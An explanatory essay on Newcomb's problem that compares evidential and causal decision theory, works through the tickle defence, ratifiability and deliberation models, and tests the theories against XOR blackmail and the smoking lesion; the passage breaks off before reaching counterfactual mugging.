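# Why evidential decision theory one-boxes in Newcomb's problem, and what counterfactual mugging adds

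## Newcomb's problem and its two decision points

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. An agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the closed box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"), and she keeps whatever is inside. Earlier, a predictor that is right 99% of the time forecast her choice. It put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all of this except which forecast the predictor made. She cares only about money and values every dollar equally.

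| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, the bottom row pays $1,000 more, which looks like a conclusive reason to take both boxes. Yet people who take both usually leave with $1,000, while people who take one usually leave with $1,000,000. Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years over which of these facts should settle the choice, mostly as a dispute between two theories of rational choice. A separate question, easy to confuse with that dispute, is whether to judge the choice as it looks in front of the boxes or as it looked before the predictor did anything.

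The physicist William Newcomb invented the puzzle in 1960, according to the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) recounts that David Kruskal of Princeton, a friend of both Newcomb and the philosopher Robert Nozick, told Nozick about it at a cocktail party. Nozick wrote about it in his dissertation and then published "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice" in 1969. The *Journal of Philosophy* called what followed "Newcombmania". *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) notes that Nozick returned to the problem in 1974 and 1993.

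Nozick asked only for "enormous confidence" in the predictor, in the passage that *Egan and Agents* quotes, and did not specify 99%. Later writers have chosen their own numbers. The textbook chapter uses 95%, and Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* describes 67 earlier trials without an error. Gallow uses 60% in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of a collection of essays, and explains that such a figure has to be a pair of conditional probabilities. For 99%, the chance that the predictor forecast one-boxing must be 0.99 given that the agent one-boxes, and the chance that it forecast two-boxing must be 0.99 given that she two-boxes. An overall success rate of 99% would not be enough. If 99% of people one-box, a predictor that forecast one-boxing for everybody would be right 99% of the time, but nobody's choice would be evidence about what was in the box.

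According to Arbital, Newcomb had the predictor leave the closed box empty for anyone who tried to decide by flipping a coin, so randomizing doesn't help. The problem also stipulates that nothing the agent does in front of the boxes changes the forecast. But Gallow reports that Huw Price and Yang Liu think an agent in this position should regard her decision as causing the forecast. If they are right, the two theories below no longer disagree about the case. This report follows the usual reading, in which the contents of the boxes are already settled and the choice has no influence on them.

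### The two formulas

Both theories rank acts by expected value, which is an average of how good an act's possible outcomes are, with each outcome weighted by a probability. They disagree about which probability to use.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses probabilities conditional on performing the act:

$$V(a)=\sum_{s}\Pr(s\mid a)\,u(a,s)$$

Here *a* is an act, and *s* ranges over a set of states of the world, exactly one of which obtains. The term *u*(*a*, *s*) is the utility of doing *a* when *s* obtains, and Pr(*s* | *a*) is the probability of *s* supposing the agent does *a*.

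Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they would bring about, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence:

$$U(a)=\sum_{s}\Pr(s)\,u(a,s)$$

The probability is no longer conditional on the act, but the states must now be causally independent of the act, meaning that the act has no influence on which state obtains.

A case without predictors shows what the restriction does. The textbook chapter describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Passing is worth 1 to her if she studies and 5 if she does not, while failing is worth −8 if she studies and −2 if she does not. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. Under the evidential formula, studying is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1 and not studying is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

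If the states in the causal formula are "pass" and "fail", the formula favors not studying whatever their probabilities, since 5 beats 1 and −2 beats −8. This is plainly a mistake. The restriction prevents it because studying influences whether she passes, which makes "pass" and "fail" inadmissible as states. Admissible states would be "she would pass either way", "she would pass only if she studied" and "she would fail either way". With probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, which fit her confidence levels, the causal formula yields 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for not studying, the same as before.

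States of this sort are a simple version of what David Lewis called dependency hypotheses, which describe how the things an agent cares about do and do not depend causally on her present acts. Some other formulations of CDT use the probabilities of conditionals, such as "if she were to study, she would pass". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* notes that the main versions agree about Newcomb's problem, so the choice between them does not matter here.

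Suppose the states are causally independent of the acts. If Pr(*s* | *a*) equals Pr(*s*) for every state and act, the two sums match term by term, so the theories can disagree only if some act is evidence about a state that it does not influence. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who set out the contrast in 1978, described *V* as measuring an act's value as news and *U* as measuring its efficacy in attaining the agent's goals. Studying is good news about the exam because it helps the student pass, whereas one-boxing is good news about a box that somebody else has already filled and has no effect on what is inside.

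### Before the prediction and after it

In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, the philosopher Schwarz describes teaching the case to undergraduates and noticing that few of his one-boxers were following EDT. They argued that committing to one-boxing would make it likely that the million goes into the box, which is reasoning about a time before the predictor acts. That may be a good argument, but it differs from the argument that taking one box is evidence that the million is already there.

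The first decision point comes before the predictor makes its prediction and before the agent learns anything that bears on the payoffs. In the textbook's version, a demon scans the agent's brain the night before, so the first point falls earlier that evening. The second comes when the agent acts, with the prediction fixed and whatever information the case supplies. In Newcomb's problem, this is when she stands in front of the boxes.

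The agent need not have been thinking about boxes at the first point, or even have existed. The textbook's agent doesn't know about the scan when it happens, and *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) considers a version in which the predictor makes its prediction before the agent is born. One can still ask which choice looks best from that point, using the probabilities of someone who knows the rules of the game but not how this round will go. Whether the agent could have done anything about it at the time is a separate question, and an unborn agent could not have.

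An act is something the agent can do at a given point, such as taking the closed box. A policy is a rule, assessed from the first point, that says what to do after each possible observation, such as "if the forecast is rain, take the umbrella; otherwise leave it at home". Yudkowsky, in *Updateless decision theories*, describes a policy as a mapping from sense inputs to actions. Meacham uses a "comprehensive strategy", which assigns an act to every decision problem an agent might ever face, whereas a policy here covers only one problem. In Newcomb's problem, the agent facing the boxes observes nothing that would distinguish a full closed box from an empty one, so a policy needs to cover only one situation, and the available policies are "one-box" and "two-box".

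According to *Decision Theory*, an entry on Encyclopedia.com, few people now think that any sequence of decisions can be reduced to a single choice among contingency plans, though early decision theorists did. If it could, there would be little point in distinguishing the two decision points, since choosing the best plan at the start would settle every later act.

Updating means replacing earlier probabilities with probabilities conditional on what one has learned. Someone who rolls a die without seeing the result gives a six a probability of 1/6, then raises it to 1/3 on hearing that the number is even. Updating is easy to confuse with the use of conditional probabilities in EDT's formula because the arithmetic is the same. An agent who updates has learned something and gives up her old probabilities, whereas in the formula she only supposes that she does *a*, works out what would then be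 likely, and does the same for each alternative. An evidential reasoner at the second decision point first updates on what she knows and then supposes each act in turn.

The last of these is commitment, also called binding, which is an act at the first point that makes the later act certain. A guest who locks her car keys in a friend's safe before the drinking starts has committed herself to not driving home. Schwarz compares a committed agent to an automaton, because she executes a plan when the time comes and it would be wrong to say that she decides to one-box. Meacham distinguishes two possible meanings of binding: an extra option that leads straight to the outcome of a plan, and the willpower to carry a plan through. Commitment here means the extra option. It is stronger than a disposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who prepares for Newcomb's problem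 by cultivating a disposition to one-box and whose eventual one-boxing is "still freely chosen". A theory can still assess that person's choice in front of the boxes, but a committed agent has no choice left to assess.

### What changes between the two points

The two decision points differ in what the agent can still cause and in what she knows. These often change together, but either can change without the other. Someone who drops a letter into a postbox can no longer alter it, though she has learned nothing about how the recipient will take it. Hearing a forecast of rain teaches her a good deal about tomorrow's weather, which she could never influence anyway.

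The two decision points in Newcomb's problem differ in what the agent can cause, but hardly at all in what she knows. At the first point, she can affect the predictor's forecast if she is present and its scan would detect what she decides, but by the second point she no longer can. Bostrom's *The Meta-Newcomb Problem* isolates this causal difference by leaving the agent unsure whether the predictor moves before her choice or waits to observe it. Her choice determines the contents of the boxes only if the predictor waits. As for her knowledge, at the second point she can work out that the predictor has made its forecast, but she gets no hint of which one. Counterfactual mugging changes the agent's knowledge as well, because she hears the result of a coin toss before she has to choose.

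The two formulas respond to these changes differently. Both use probabilities, so new information can change either theory's verdict. Only CDT's formula explicitly refers to causal influence, by requiring states that the agent's choice does not affect. At the second decision point, the forecast meets this requirement because nothing the agent does then can affect it. At the first point it may not, just as "pass" and "fail" did not for the student. If it does not, a causal reasoner needs other states, such as whether the predictor will read her correctly. EDT has no such requirement at either point.

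Two theories and two points give four verdicts for any case:

| | Judged from the first point | Judged from the second point |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | | |
| CDT | | |

We fill each cell in the left-hand column by ranking the policies according to that row's theory, using the probabilities and causal facts at the first decision point. For the right-hand column, we rank the acts instead, using the probabilities and causal facts at the second.

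If the entries in one column differ, EDT and CDT give different verdicts at the same decision point, which is a conflict between theories. If the entries in one row differ, a single theory gives one verdict before the prediction and another at the moment of acting, which is a conflict between decision points. Neither conflict implies the other. EDT and CDT could give different verdicts at the moment of acting even if EDT's verdict is the same at both points. Alternatively, each theory's verdict could change between the two points while the theories agree at each one.

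The post *Smoking Lesion Steelman* has a similar fourfold division, into "updateful" and "updateless" versions of CDT and EDT. Under an updateless theory, the agent picks the policy that is best by first-point probabilities and follows it whatever she later observes. A left-hand cell records only which policy looked best from the first point. Someone can accept that record and still deny that she should follow the policy once she is in front of the boxes.

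## How evidential decision theory one-boxes at the second point

At the second decision point, an evidential reasoner is 99% confident of the million supposing that she one-boxes, and 1% confident of it supposing that she two-boxes. Her two sums are:

$$V(\text{one-box}) = 0.99\times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.01\times 0 = 990{,}000$$

$$V(\text{two-box}) = 0.01\times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.99\times 1{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

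So she takes one box, and it isn't close.

The sums use only the payoffs and her present conditional probabilities, which rest on what she now knows about the predictor, such as its record with earlier players. They do not include a plan, a promise, or the opinion of her earlier self. Her probability of one-boxing does not matter either, provided that she gives each act some chance. A player who has intended all week to take both boxes gets the same two numbers as a player who heard of the game a minute ago, if their conditional probabilities are the same.

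### How accurate the predictor has to be

Let *M* be the proposition that the million is in the closed box. Subtracting one sum from the other gives:

$$V(\text{one-box})-V(\text{two-box}) = 1{,}000{,}000\,[\Pr(M\mid \text{one-box})-\Pr(M\mid \text{two-box})]-1{,}000$$

This is positive when the gap between the two conditional probabilities is more than 0.001, which is the condition Lewis uses in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* for the evidential verdict. If the predictor is right with the same probability *p* about one-boxers and two-boxers, the first conditional probability is *p* and the second is 1 − *p*, so the gap is 2*p* − 1. It exceeds 0.001 when *p* exceeds 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

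Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, generalizes this to let the two accuracies differ. Their average must exceed (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. For someone who values every dollar equally, *r* is 0.001. Valuing the first thousand dollars more highly than later ones makes *r* larger, so the predictor has to be more accurate.

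Since only the average of the two accuracies matters, evidential decision theory one-boxes even with some unimpressive predictors. Suppose a predictor is right about 99% of one-boxers and only 2% of two-boxers. It puts the million in for nearly everybody, but its average accuracy is 0.505, so one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $981,000. A predictor that always predicts one-boxing has an average of exactly 0.5, which is just too low for evidential decision theory to one-box.

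Lewis used the low threshold to argue that Newcomb's problem is not science fiction. In his version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two people in separate rooms may each take $1,000, and each receives a million if and only if the other declines the thousand. The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the partner's choice in place of the forecast. The agent need only think that her partner's choice predicts her own slightly better than chance. Lewis thought each should take the thousand, however alike they are.

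### The causal reasoner's extra thousand

A causal reasoner at the same point needs the unconditional probability that the million is in the box. Call it *q*:

$$U(\text{one-box}) = 1{,}000{,}000\,q$$

$$U(\text{two-box}) = 1{,}001{,}000\,q+1{,}000\,(1-q) = 1{,}000{,}000\,q+1{,}000$$

Two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever *q* is. If one act does better than another in every state, and the agent's choice doesn't influence the state, she should take the better act. This dominance argument doesn't depend on the predictor's accuracy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Howard Sobel argued that it holds even if the predictor is certain to be right.

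An evidential reasoner agrees that two-boxing pays more in each column of the table, but she denies that this settles the matter. Dominance also favored not studying in the exam case, where the states were not independent of the acts. A causal reasoner requires the states to be causally independent of the acts, and the contents of the box meet that condition. The evidential reasoner requires probabilistic independence, which the contents lack if the predictor is at all reliable. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* observes that each camp accuses the other of something like the student's mistake.

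The same chapter has an argument for two-boxing that is harder to dismiss. In it, a friend who saw the predictor fill the boxes signals which choice would leave the agent better off. The friend will signal "take both" whether the closed box is empty or full. The agent therefore knows the advice without seeing the signal, and it seems perverse to ignore advice from someone who wants her to do well and knows everything relevant.

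The evidential reasoner can reply that a signal that would be the same either way carries no information. Her conditional probabilities remain at 0.99 and 0.01 after she receives it, and her reasons don't change. But she has to deny that one should always do what a fully informed friend would advise, while conceding that she would take both boxes herself if she could see inside.

Lewis traced the disagreement to two kinds of conditional. One-boxers are persuaded by "if I take one box, I will be a millionaire", which is very probably true and describes what to expect on learning that they take one box. Two-boxers are persuaded by a true counterfactual, that leaving the transparent box behind would cost them $1,000, which compares the two acts while holding the past fixed.

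### Managing the news

Lewis thought that following the first conditional was irrational. In *Causal Decision Theory* (1981), he objected that EDT commends "managing the news", or acting so as to get good news about matters outside one's control. In *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow spells out the complaint that evidential reasoners favor an act that brings good news even when it makes the world worse than another act would. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing makes the world $1,000 worse than two-boxing would.

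The phrase "managing the news" can make EDT sound sillier than it is. A patient might throw away an unopened letter from the hospital because she does not want to learn that she is ill. This is managing the news in the everyday sense, but it does not raise the act's *V*, since she is just as likely to be ill whether or not she opens the letter (if throwing letters away is not itself a symptom). *V* measures how likely good outcomes are given an act, and the agent's peace of mind counts only if she values it. One-boxing has a high *V* because someone who one-boxes will probably get a million dollars that she can spend.

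An evidentialist can therefore admit that she chooses whichever act would be the best news, and ask what is wrong with that. The textbook chapter adds another argument in her favor. In Richard Jeffrey's theory of utility, which underlies the standard form of EDT, an act's evidential expected value is how desirable the act is. Causal theorists must then say that a rational agent sometimes chooses the less desirable of two acts. They accept this because an act can be good news without achieving anything.

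The evidentialist's answer does not cover everything. An exercise in the same chapter shows that she would pay a large sum to stop someone from revealing the closed box's contents before she chose, which looks much more like the case of the patient with the letter. Another retort is that one-boxers at least end up rich. Lewis conceded, with regret, that the argument over this retort is a standoff.

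### The tickle defence and ratifiability

Ellery Eells defended EDT differently, by arguing that an evidential reasoner who knows herself well enough takes both boxes. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* quotes his claim that EDT gives the correct prescriptions to a decision maker who properly monitors her deliberation, for example by knowing her own beliefs and desires.

He starts by asking how anyone could forecast the choice. Presumably some earlier state of the agent causes both the forecast and the choice. The choice is evidence about the forecast only because it is evidence about that state. If the agent already knew which state she had been in, choosing one box would give her no further evidence about what the predictor did.

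Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, illustrates this with an agent who feels a tickle in her left little finger exactly when the million is in the box. Write *T* for what she knows about the tickle. Then:

$$\Pr(M\mid \text{one-box}, T)=\Pr(M\mid \text{two-box}, T)$$

The tickle "screens off" the million from the act. The two conditional probabilities are then equal, so the evidential formula puts two-boxing ahead by $1,000, as the causal formula does. The idea is most persuasive in medical cases such as the smoking lesion, where the tickle is a craving the agent can feel.

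People feel no tickle when they face Newcomb's boxes, but Eells thought a rational agent always has a substitute he called a metatickle, which is a proposition describing her own beliefs and desires. He assumed that a common cause can lead a rational person to an act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best. If she believes this about herself and knows what her beliefs and desires are, she already has all the evidence the act could give her. José Luis Bermúdez takes a similar view of realistic cases in the collection that Gallow reviews. He expects people to be able to gather the available information about the forecast before they choose, and he does not call a case a Newcomb problem if EDT and CDT agree about it.

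It is unclear which beliefs and desires are supposed to make up the metatickle. Suppose the agent introspects and finds the attitudes of a typical one-boxer. She becomes 99% confident that the million is there whatever she does. That gives her a reason to take both boxes, so she no longer has the attitudes she just discovered. Jeffrey's version avoids this problem by using the agent's attitudes at the end of deliberation. In a passage that Huttegger quotes, Jeffrey held that a choice reflects the agent's final probabilities and desirabilities, not her initial ones.

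Jeffrey built a test on this idea, which he called ratifiability. An act is ratifiable if, on the supposition that the agent has finally decided to do it, no alternative has a higher expected value. The test relies on a distinction between deciding on an act and performing it, because something could still intervene between the two. Suppose that the predictor forecasts decisions with 99% accuracy, and that a last-minute slip would tell the agent nothing about the forecast. The expected values are then:

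| | She performs one-boxing | She performs two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| She has decided to one-box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| She has decided to two-box | $10,000 | $11,000 |

In the top row, she has decided to one-box but two-boxing does better, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. In the bottom row, she has decided to two-box and that is the better act, so two-boxing is ratifiable. Eells's argument was meant to derive this result from the evidential formula alone, given enough self-knowledge, whereas ratifiability is an additional requirement. An agent who has not yet decided can still calculate that one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, but she cannot act on that comparison because one-boxing fails the requirement.

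### Deliberation as a process

Both defenses assume that the act is informative when the agent starts to deliberate and uninformative when she finishes. Brian Skyrms asked whether deliberation would produce this change. His model tracks the probability *x* she assigns to ending up with both boxes. It rises while two-boxing has the higher evidential value, falls while one-boxing does, and stays constant when the two values are equal.

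If deliberation left her conditional probabilities at 0.99 and 0.01, *x* would fall to zero and she would one-box. To represent Eells's idea, Skyrms supposed instead that the gap between them shrinks to nothing as she becomes certain of either act. When she is undecided, the gap is wide, so one-boxing looks better and *x* falls. As *x* approaches zero, the gap narrows, and once the gap is below 0.001, two-boxing looks better and *x* rises again. She therefore settles where the gap is exactly 0.001 and the acts have equal value, nearly but not completely certain that she will take one box.

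There is a second balancing point close to *x* = 1. If she starts above it, she becomes certain that she will two-box, and if she starts below it, she drifts down to the state of indecision. The range of starting points that lead to two-boxing depends on how fast the gap closes. For example, if the gap is 3.92*x*(1 − *x*), it is 0.98 when she is evenly divided, and the two balancing points are at about *x* = 0.00026 and *x* = 0.99974. She then reaches two-boxing only if she was almost certain of it at the start. A causal reasoner would say that one-boxing is impermissible, so this is a poor reconciliation.

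Eells responded with a model in which the agent also feels some urgency to act, which pushes her out of indecision. Huttegger objects that a rule that depends on how impatient she is while deliberating is no longer EDT, because that impatience is not part of how she values the outcomes.

Huttegger keeps Skyrms's rule for *x* but replaces his assumption that the conditional probabilities converge only as the agent becomes certain what she will do. In Huttegger's model, they move toward each other throughout deliberation, however undecided she is, because she keeps learning about her own inclinations, and they stay equal once they become equal.

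An agent who starts at 0.99 and 0.01 may at first lean increasingly toward one box, even as the gap between the two numbers closes. When the gap reaches 0.001, the two acts have the same value, which is where Skyrms's agent stopped. Huttegger's agent continues to reflect, because her act is still correlated with the million and there may be more to find out. The gap narrows further, two-boxing pulls ahead, and *x* climbs to 1, so she ends up certain that she will take both boxes. Huttegger adds that even if she paused at the point of equal value, the slightest further loss of correlation would move her toward two-boxing.

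In the simplest version of the model, the agent ends up believing there is a 50% chance that the closed box contains the million. This is an odd belief for someone who is about to take both boxes when the predictor is reliable. It results from a simplifying assumption that the two conditional probabilities always add up to 1. Without that assumption, they can converge on other values, and under one natural stipulation the agent becomes sure that the closed box is empty.

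Huttegger's argument depends mostly on the assumption that the gap keeps closing. Assuming that it eventually falls below 0.001 and stays there already implies that the evidential formula favors two-boxing. Huttegger also shows that deliberation need not stall before reaching that point. Whether the gap closes depends on what the agent can learn about herself, and Huttegger does not claim that she can always learn enough. Her deliberation may repeat itself without producing information. She may also believe that the predictor knows more than she does about how she makes decisions, in which case even perfect knowledge of her beliefs and desires would leave her act correlated with the forecast. If too much correlation remains, she may one-box.

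Huttegger regards such an agent as compromised, because the agent believes that something other than her beliefs, desires and decision rule affects what she does. Huttegger says that an agent free of such influences acts with "integrity", and that the two theories agree for such an agent. Lewis had similarly conceded, in a passage that Huttegger quotes, that a fully rational agent cannot face a Newcomb problem if full rationality includes self-knowledge, but he wanted a decision theory for partly rational agents as well. Huttegger answers that one should compare the two theories at their best, and that imperfect agents will have trouble applying CDT too.

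That is a fair way to compare theories, but it doesn't help a real person facing the boxes who is unsure how her choices come about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Horwich objected to Eells that someone can know her beliefs and desires and still not know how they produce her choice. Sobel (1991), in *Non-dominance, third person and non-action newcomb problems, and metatickles*, argued that even ideal evidential and causal reasoners would act differently in some Newcomb problems where neither act dominates.

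### A predictor that tracks the act itself

How easily an agent can learn what the predictor knows about her depends on the method of prediction. For example, the predictor might read her beliefs and desires from a brain scan and infer what a person with those attitudes would decide. The agent can, at least in principle, discover the same facts by introspection. If she then decided to take both boxes but found her hand closing on only the opaque one, she would attribute this to a slip that the predictor had not foreseen, and she would still expect that box to be empty.

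Now suppose the predictor runs a simulation. Lewis treated this as the paradigm of a predictive process. The predictor makes a replica of the agent, puts it in a replica of her situation, and sees whether it takes the thousand. The replica could be a physical duplicate or a computer simulation. Like the agent, it introspects, identifies its metatickle and comes to a decision, and the predictor bases the forecast on what it finally does. If the simulation is detailed enough to reproduce slips, an agent who finds her hand closing on one box should think that the replica's hand probably did the same and that the million is there.

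The ratifiability test then gives the opposite result, that one-boxing is ratifiable and two-boxing is not. For an agent who has decided to one-box, one-boxing has an expected value of $990,000 and switching to two-boxing at the last moment has an expected value of $11,000, because the forecast matches what the agent does rather than what the agent decided.

The evidential reason to one-box disappears only if the agent knows herself almost completely. Lewis argued that someone who is still deliberating must be unsure about her credences, her utilities or the standard of rationality she will follow, because otherwise she would already know what she would do. A replica that shares whatever she is unsure about can still be informative. If it still predicted her act with 51% accuracy after all her introspection, one-boxing would have an expected value of $510,000 and two-boxing $491,000.

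A simulation does not guarantee that the correlation persists, though. On Huttegger's account, if the agent's act results entirely from attitudes she fully knows, watching a replica reveals nothing she couldn't have worked out. The correlation persists only to the extent that the replica reproduces something about how she chooses that she cannot inspect. And if she becomes certain that she will two-box, the usual ratio no longer defines the probability of the million given one-boxing, so the evidential formula cannot compare the two acts.

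Reuben Stern reaches the same dependence by a different argument in the collection that Gallow reviews. An evidential reasoner should keep the thousand if she thinks she has some way of choosing that the predictor cannot anticipate, and give it up if she thinks the predictor can anticipate every way of choosing open to her. Gallow points out that a causal reasoner keeps it in both cases. The 99% figures in Newcomb's problem therefore have to be the agent's probabilities when she acts, given everything she then knows, including what she has learned about herself. An evidential reasoner with those probabilities one-boxes.

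## Whether that reason depends on the first point

An evidential reasoner takes one box because of the probabilities she holds at the second decision point, when she is in front of the boxes. But perhaps those probabilities give her a reason to one-box only because she would have wanted to settle on one-boxing at the first point, before the predictor acted. The simplest check is to remove the earlier opportunity and see whether she still has that reason.

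### Hearing of the game too late

In Gallow's version of the puzzle, an evil genius scanned the agent's brain several years ago without her knowledge. Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018) quotes a similar version by James Joyce, in which a psychologist stops the agent on her way to the bank on Monday and offers her a thousand-dollar bill. The previous Friday, he deposited a million dollars in her account if he predicted she would refuse the bill, and nothing if he predicted she would accept it.

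She could not have resolved on Friday to refuse an offer she had never heard of. But EDT's formula does not depend on when she found out about the game. If she now thinks the psychologist is 99% accurate, refusing is still worth $990,000 to her and accepting is worth $11,000.

Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, which Greene discusses, fails this check. A resolute chooser who hears about the game before the prediction sees that one-boxing is the better plan, resolves to follow it, and later does. If she hears about it afterwards, she has made no resolution and takes both boxes. Schwarz's undergraduates argued that committing to one-boxing would probably get the million into the box. Their argument also fails for someone who hears about the game after the prediction.

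In the version where the predictor acts before the agent is born, her way of making decisions does not exist yet at the time. Greene thinks that we therefore cannot learn from this case about the effects of using a decision theory, because no theory the agent uses could influence the prediction. At most, Greene thinks, we could study the effects of an "agent generator" that produces one kind of agent or another. The evidential reasoner does the same calculation as before and takes one box.

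These variants leave her choice unchanged only if her conditional probabilities stay at 0.99 and 0.01. A predictor working from her parents' genes might rely on a trait that she can discover in herself. Once she knows about the trait, her act could give her no further evidence about the prediction, as in the tickle defence. She would then take both boxes because of what she knows at the second point, not because she missed the first.

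Late notice removes her earlier opportunity to choose, but it does not rule out that she is unknowingly following the policy that would have looked best before the prediction, because that policy is also to one-box. Ruling this out requires a case in which the best policy from the first point differs from the best act at the second.

### XOR blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) devised such a case in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, and Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) retold it with termites in *Functional Decision Theory*. A homeowner hears a rumor that her house has an infestation, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor checks whether the rumor is true and predicts whether she would pay $1,000 if she received a certain letter. It sends the letter if either the house has termites or she would pay, but not both, a condition logicians call "XOR". The letter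 explains this arrangement and asks for the $1,000.

Suppose that she thinks there is a 1% chance of termites before any letter arrives. Her policy then settles when she gets one:

| | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | No letter; she loses $1,000,000 | Letter; she loses $1,000 |
| Refuse if the letter comes | Letter; she loses $1,000,000 | No letter; she loses nothing |

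The expected losses are:

$$\text{Pay: } 0.01\times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.99\times 1{,}000 = 10{,}990$$

$$\text{Refuse: } 0.01\times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.99\times 0 = 10{,}000$$

Neither policy affects whether there are termites, and adopting one is no evidence about them, so an evidential reasoner at the first point prefers to refuse.

Then the letter comes. If she pays, there are no termites and she loses $1,000, and if she refuses, there are termites and she loses $1,000,000. So she pays. The same formula that led her to one-box now leads her to go against the policy she would have chosen at the first point. Someone who one-boxed because she would have chosen to at the first point would refuse to pay here.

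Before the letter, there was no correlation between termites and the homeowner's willingness to pay. The letter creates one because the predictor sends it only for certain combinations of the two. A talent scout creates the same kind of correlation by signing only people who can either sing or dance, but not both. Singing and dancing may be unrelated in the population, but if one of the scout's clients can't sing, he can dance. Paying becomes evidence about the house only once the homeowner has updated on the letter. This reason can't come from the first point, because it did not exist there.

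The predictor could ask for much more than $1,000, because an evidential reasoner who has the letter would pay anything under $1,000,000. If the demand is $900,000, a policy of paying has an expected loss of $901,000. In Soares and Fallenstein's original version, the victim is an artificial agent that trades stocks and estimates a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who can predict its behavior asks for $100 million. A policy of paying then has an expected loss of $100.2 million, compared with $0.6 million for a policy of refusing.

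The predictor can also be fallible. If it predicts her response with 99% accuracy, whether or not the house has termites, then the letter leaves the chance of termites at about 0.01% if she pays and 50% if she refuses. With the demand back at $1,000, her expected losses are about $1,100 if she pays and $500,000 if she refuses, so she still pays.

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, neither the tickle defence nor ratifiability stops her from paying, because she pays even if she knows perfectly well that she will. This is right for their predictor, which is never wrong about what she does. If the predictor read only her intentions and could miss a last-minute slip, an agent who knew her own intentions would learn nothing further from her act. Against the infallible predictor, she avoids paying only if she gives paying a probability of zero, and then the formula cannot evaluate paying. Yudkowsky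 and Soares follow Joyce in thinking that this does not count in EDT's favour, since somebody else would have to identify the right act and convince her in advance that she will choose it.

Yudkowsky's *termite dilemma* objects to the name "blackmail", and in its version the predictor says that it did not put the termites there. The usual verdict is that the homeowner should refuse to pay. Paying does not affect whether the house has termites, so a causal reasoner refuses at both points. *New paper* (2017) credits EDT with success in Newcomb's problem but presents XOR blackmail as a failure of the theory. It is an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares worked on these problems. An evidentialist can answer that people who get the letter and pay lose far less than people who get it and refuse. This is true, but payers get the letter 99% of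 the time and refusers get it 1% of the time.

### The smoking lesion

In XOR blackmail, the evidential reasoner acts against the policy that EDT itself recommends at the first point, whereas in the smoking lesion she acts against the policy that would have the best effects.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time, and smoking itself does no harm. An agent who cannot tell whether she has the lesion values smoking at $1,000 and survival at $1,000,000. If smoking guarantees that she has the lesion and abstaining guarantees that she doesn't, the expected values are the same as in Newcomb's problem, $990,000 for abstaining and $11,000 for smoking.

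Without the tickle defence, an evidential reasoner abstains from smoking. She would also choose abstaining as a policy before the lesion formed, because adopting that policy would be evidence that she wouldn't develop it. A causal reasoner chooses smoking in both cases because neither the act nor the policy affects the lesion.

Yudkowsky and Soares, citing the philosopher Simon Burgess for the idea, show the difference from Newcomb's problem by offering a causal reasoner two commitments. The first would bind her to one-box and takes effect before the prediction. The second would bind her not to smoke and takes effect before the cancer spreads. She accepts the first because it makes the million more likely, and rejects the second because it doesn't improve her chance of survival.

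Suppose the evidential reasoner one-boxed because an earlier commitment to one-boxing would have brought her the million. She would then have no similar reason to avoid smoking, since committing herself would not have kept the lesion away. But she does avoid it, and by the same sum. The verdicts in the two cases are:

| | Judged from the first point | Judged from the second point |
|---|---|---|
| XOR blackmail, EDT | Refuse | Pay |
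| XOR blackmail, CDT | Refuse | Refuse |
| Smoking lesion, EDT | Abstain | Abstain |
| Smoking lesion, CDT | Smoke | Smoke |

The smoking lesion is the weaker evidence of the two. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call the problem badly confused and recommend that philosophers abandon it. The problem requires the agent to be unsure of her own desires. If everyone in her population reasoned evidentially, nobody would smoke, and smoking would not be correlated with the lesion. So she has to live among people who make decisions in some other way without being aware of it. A reader who finds this too contrived, or who accepts the tickle defence here, can set the lesion aside and rely on XOR blackmail.

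### The common-cause objection

None of this would persuade someone who thinks that EDT gives the act credit for something that happened earlier. On this view, one-boxing is evidence of the million only because it reveals a disposition that the predictor read. The predictor put the million in the box at the first point because of that disposition, so acting on it in front of the boxes only costs the agent $1,000. The most that can be said for one-boxing, then, is that the agent should have been a one-boxer when the predictor was looking.

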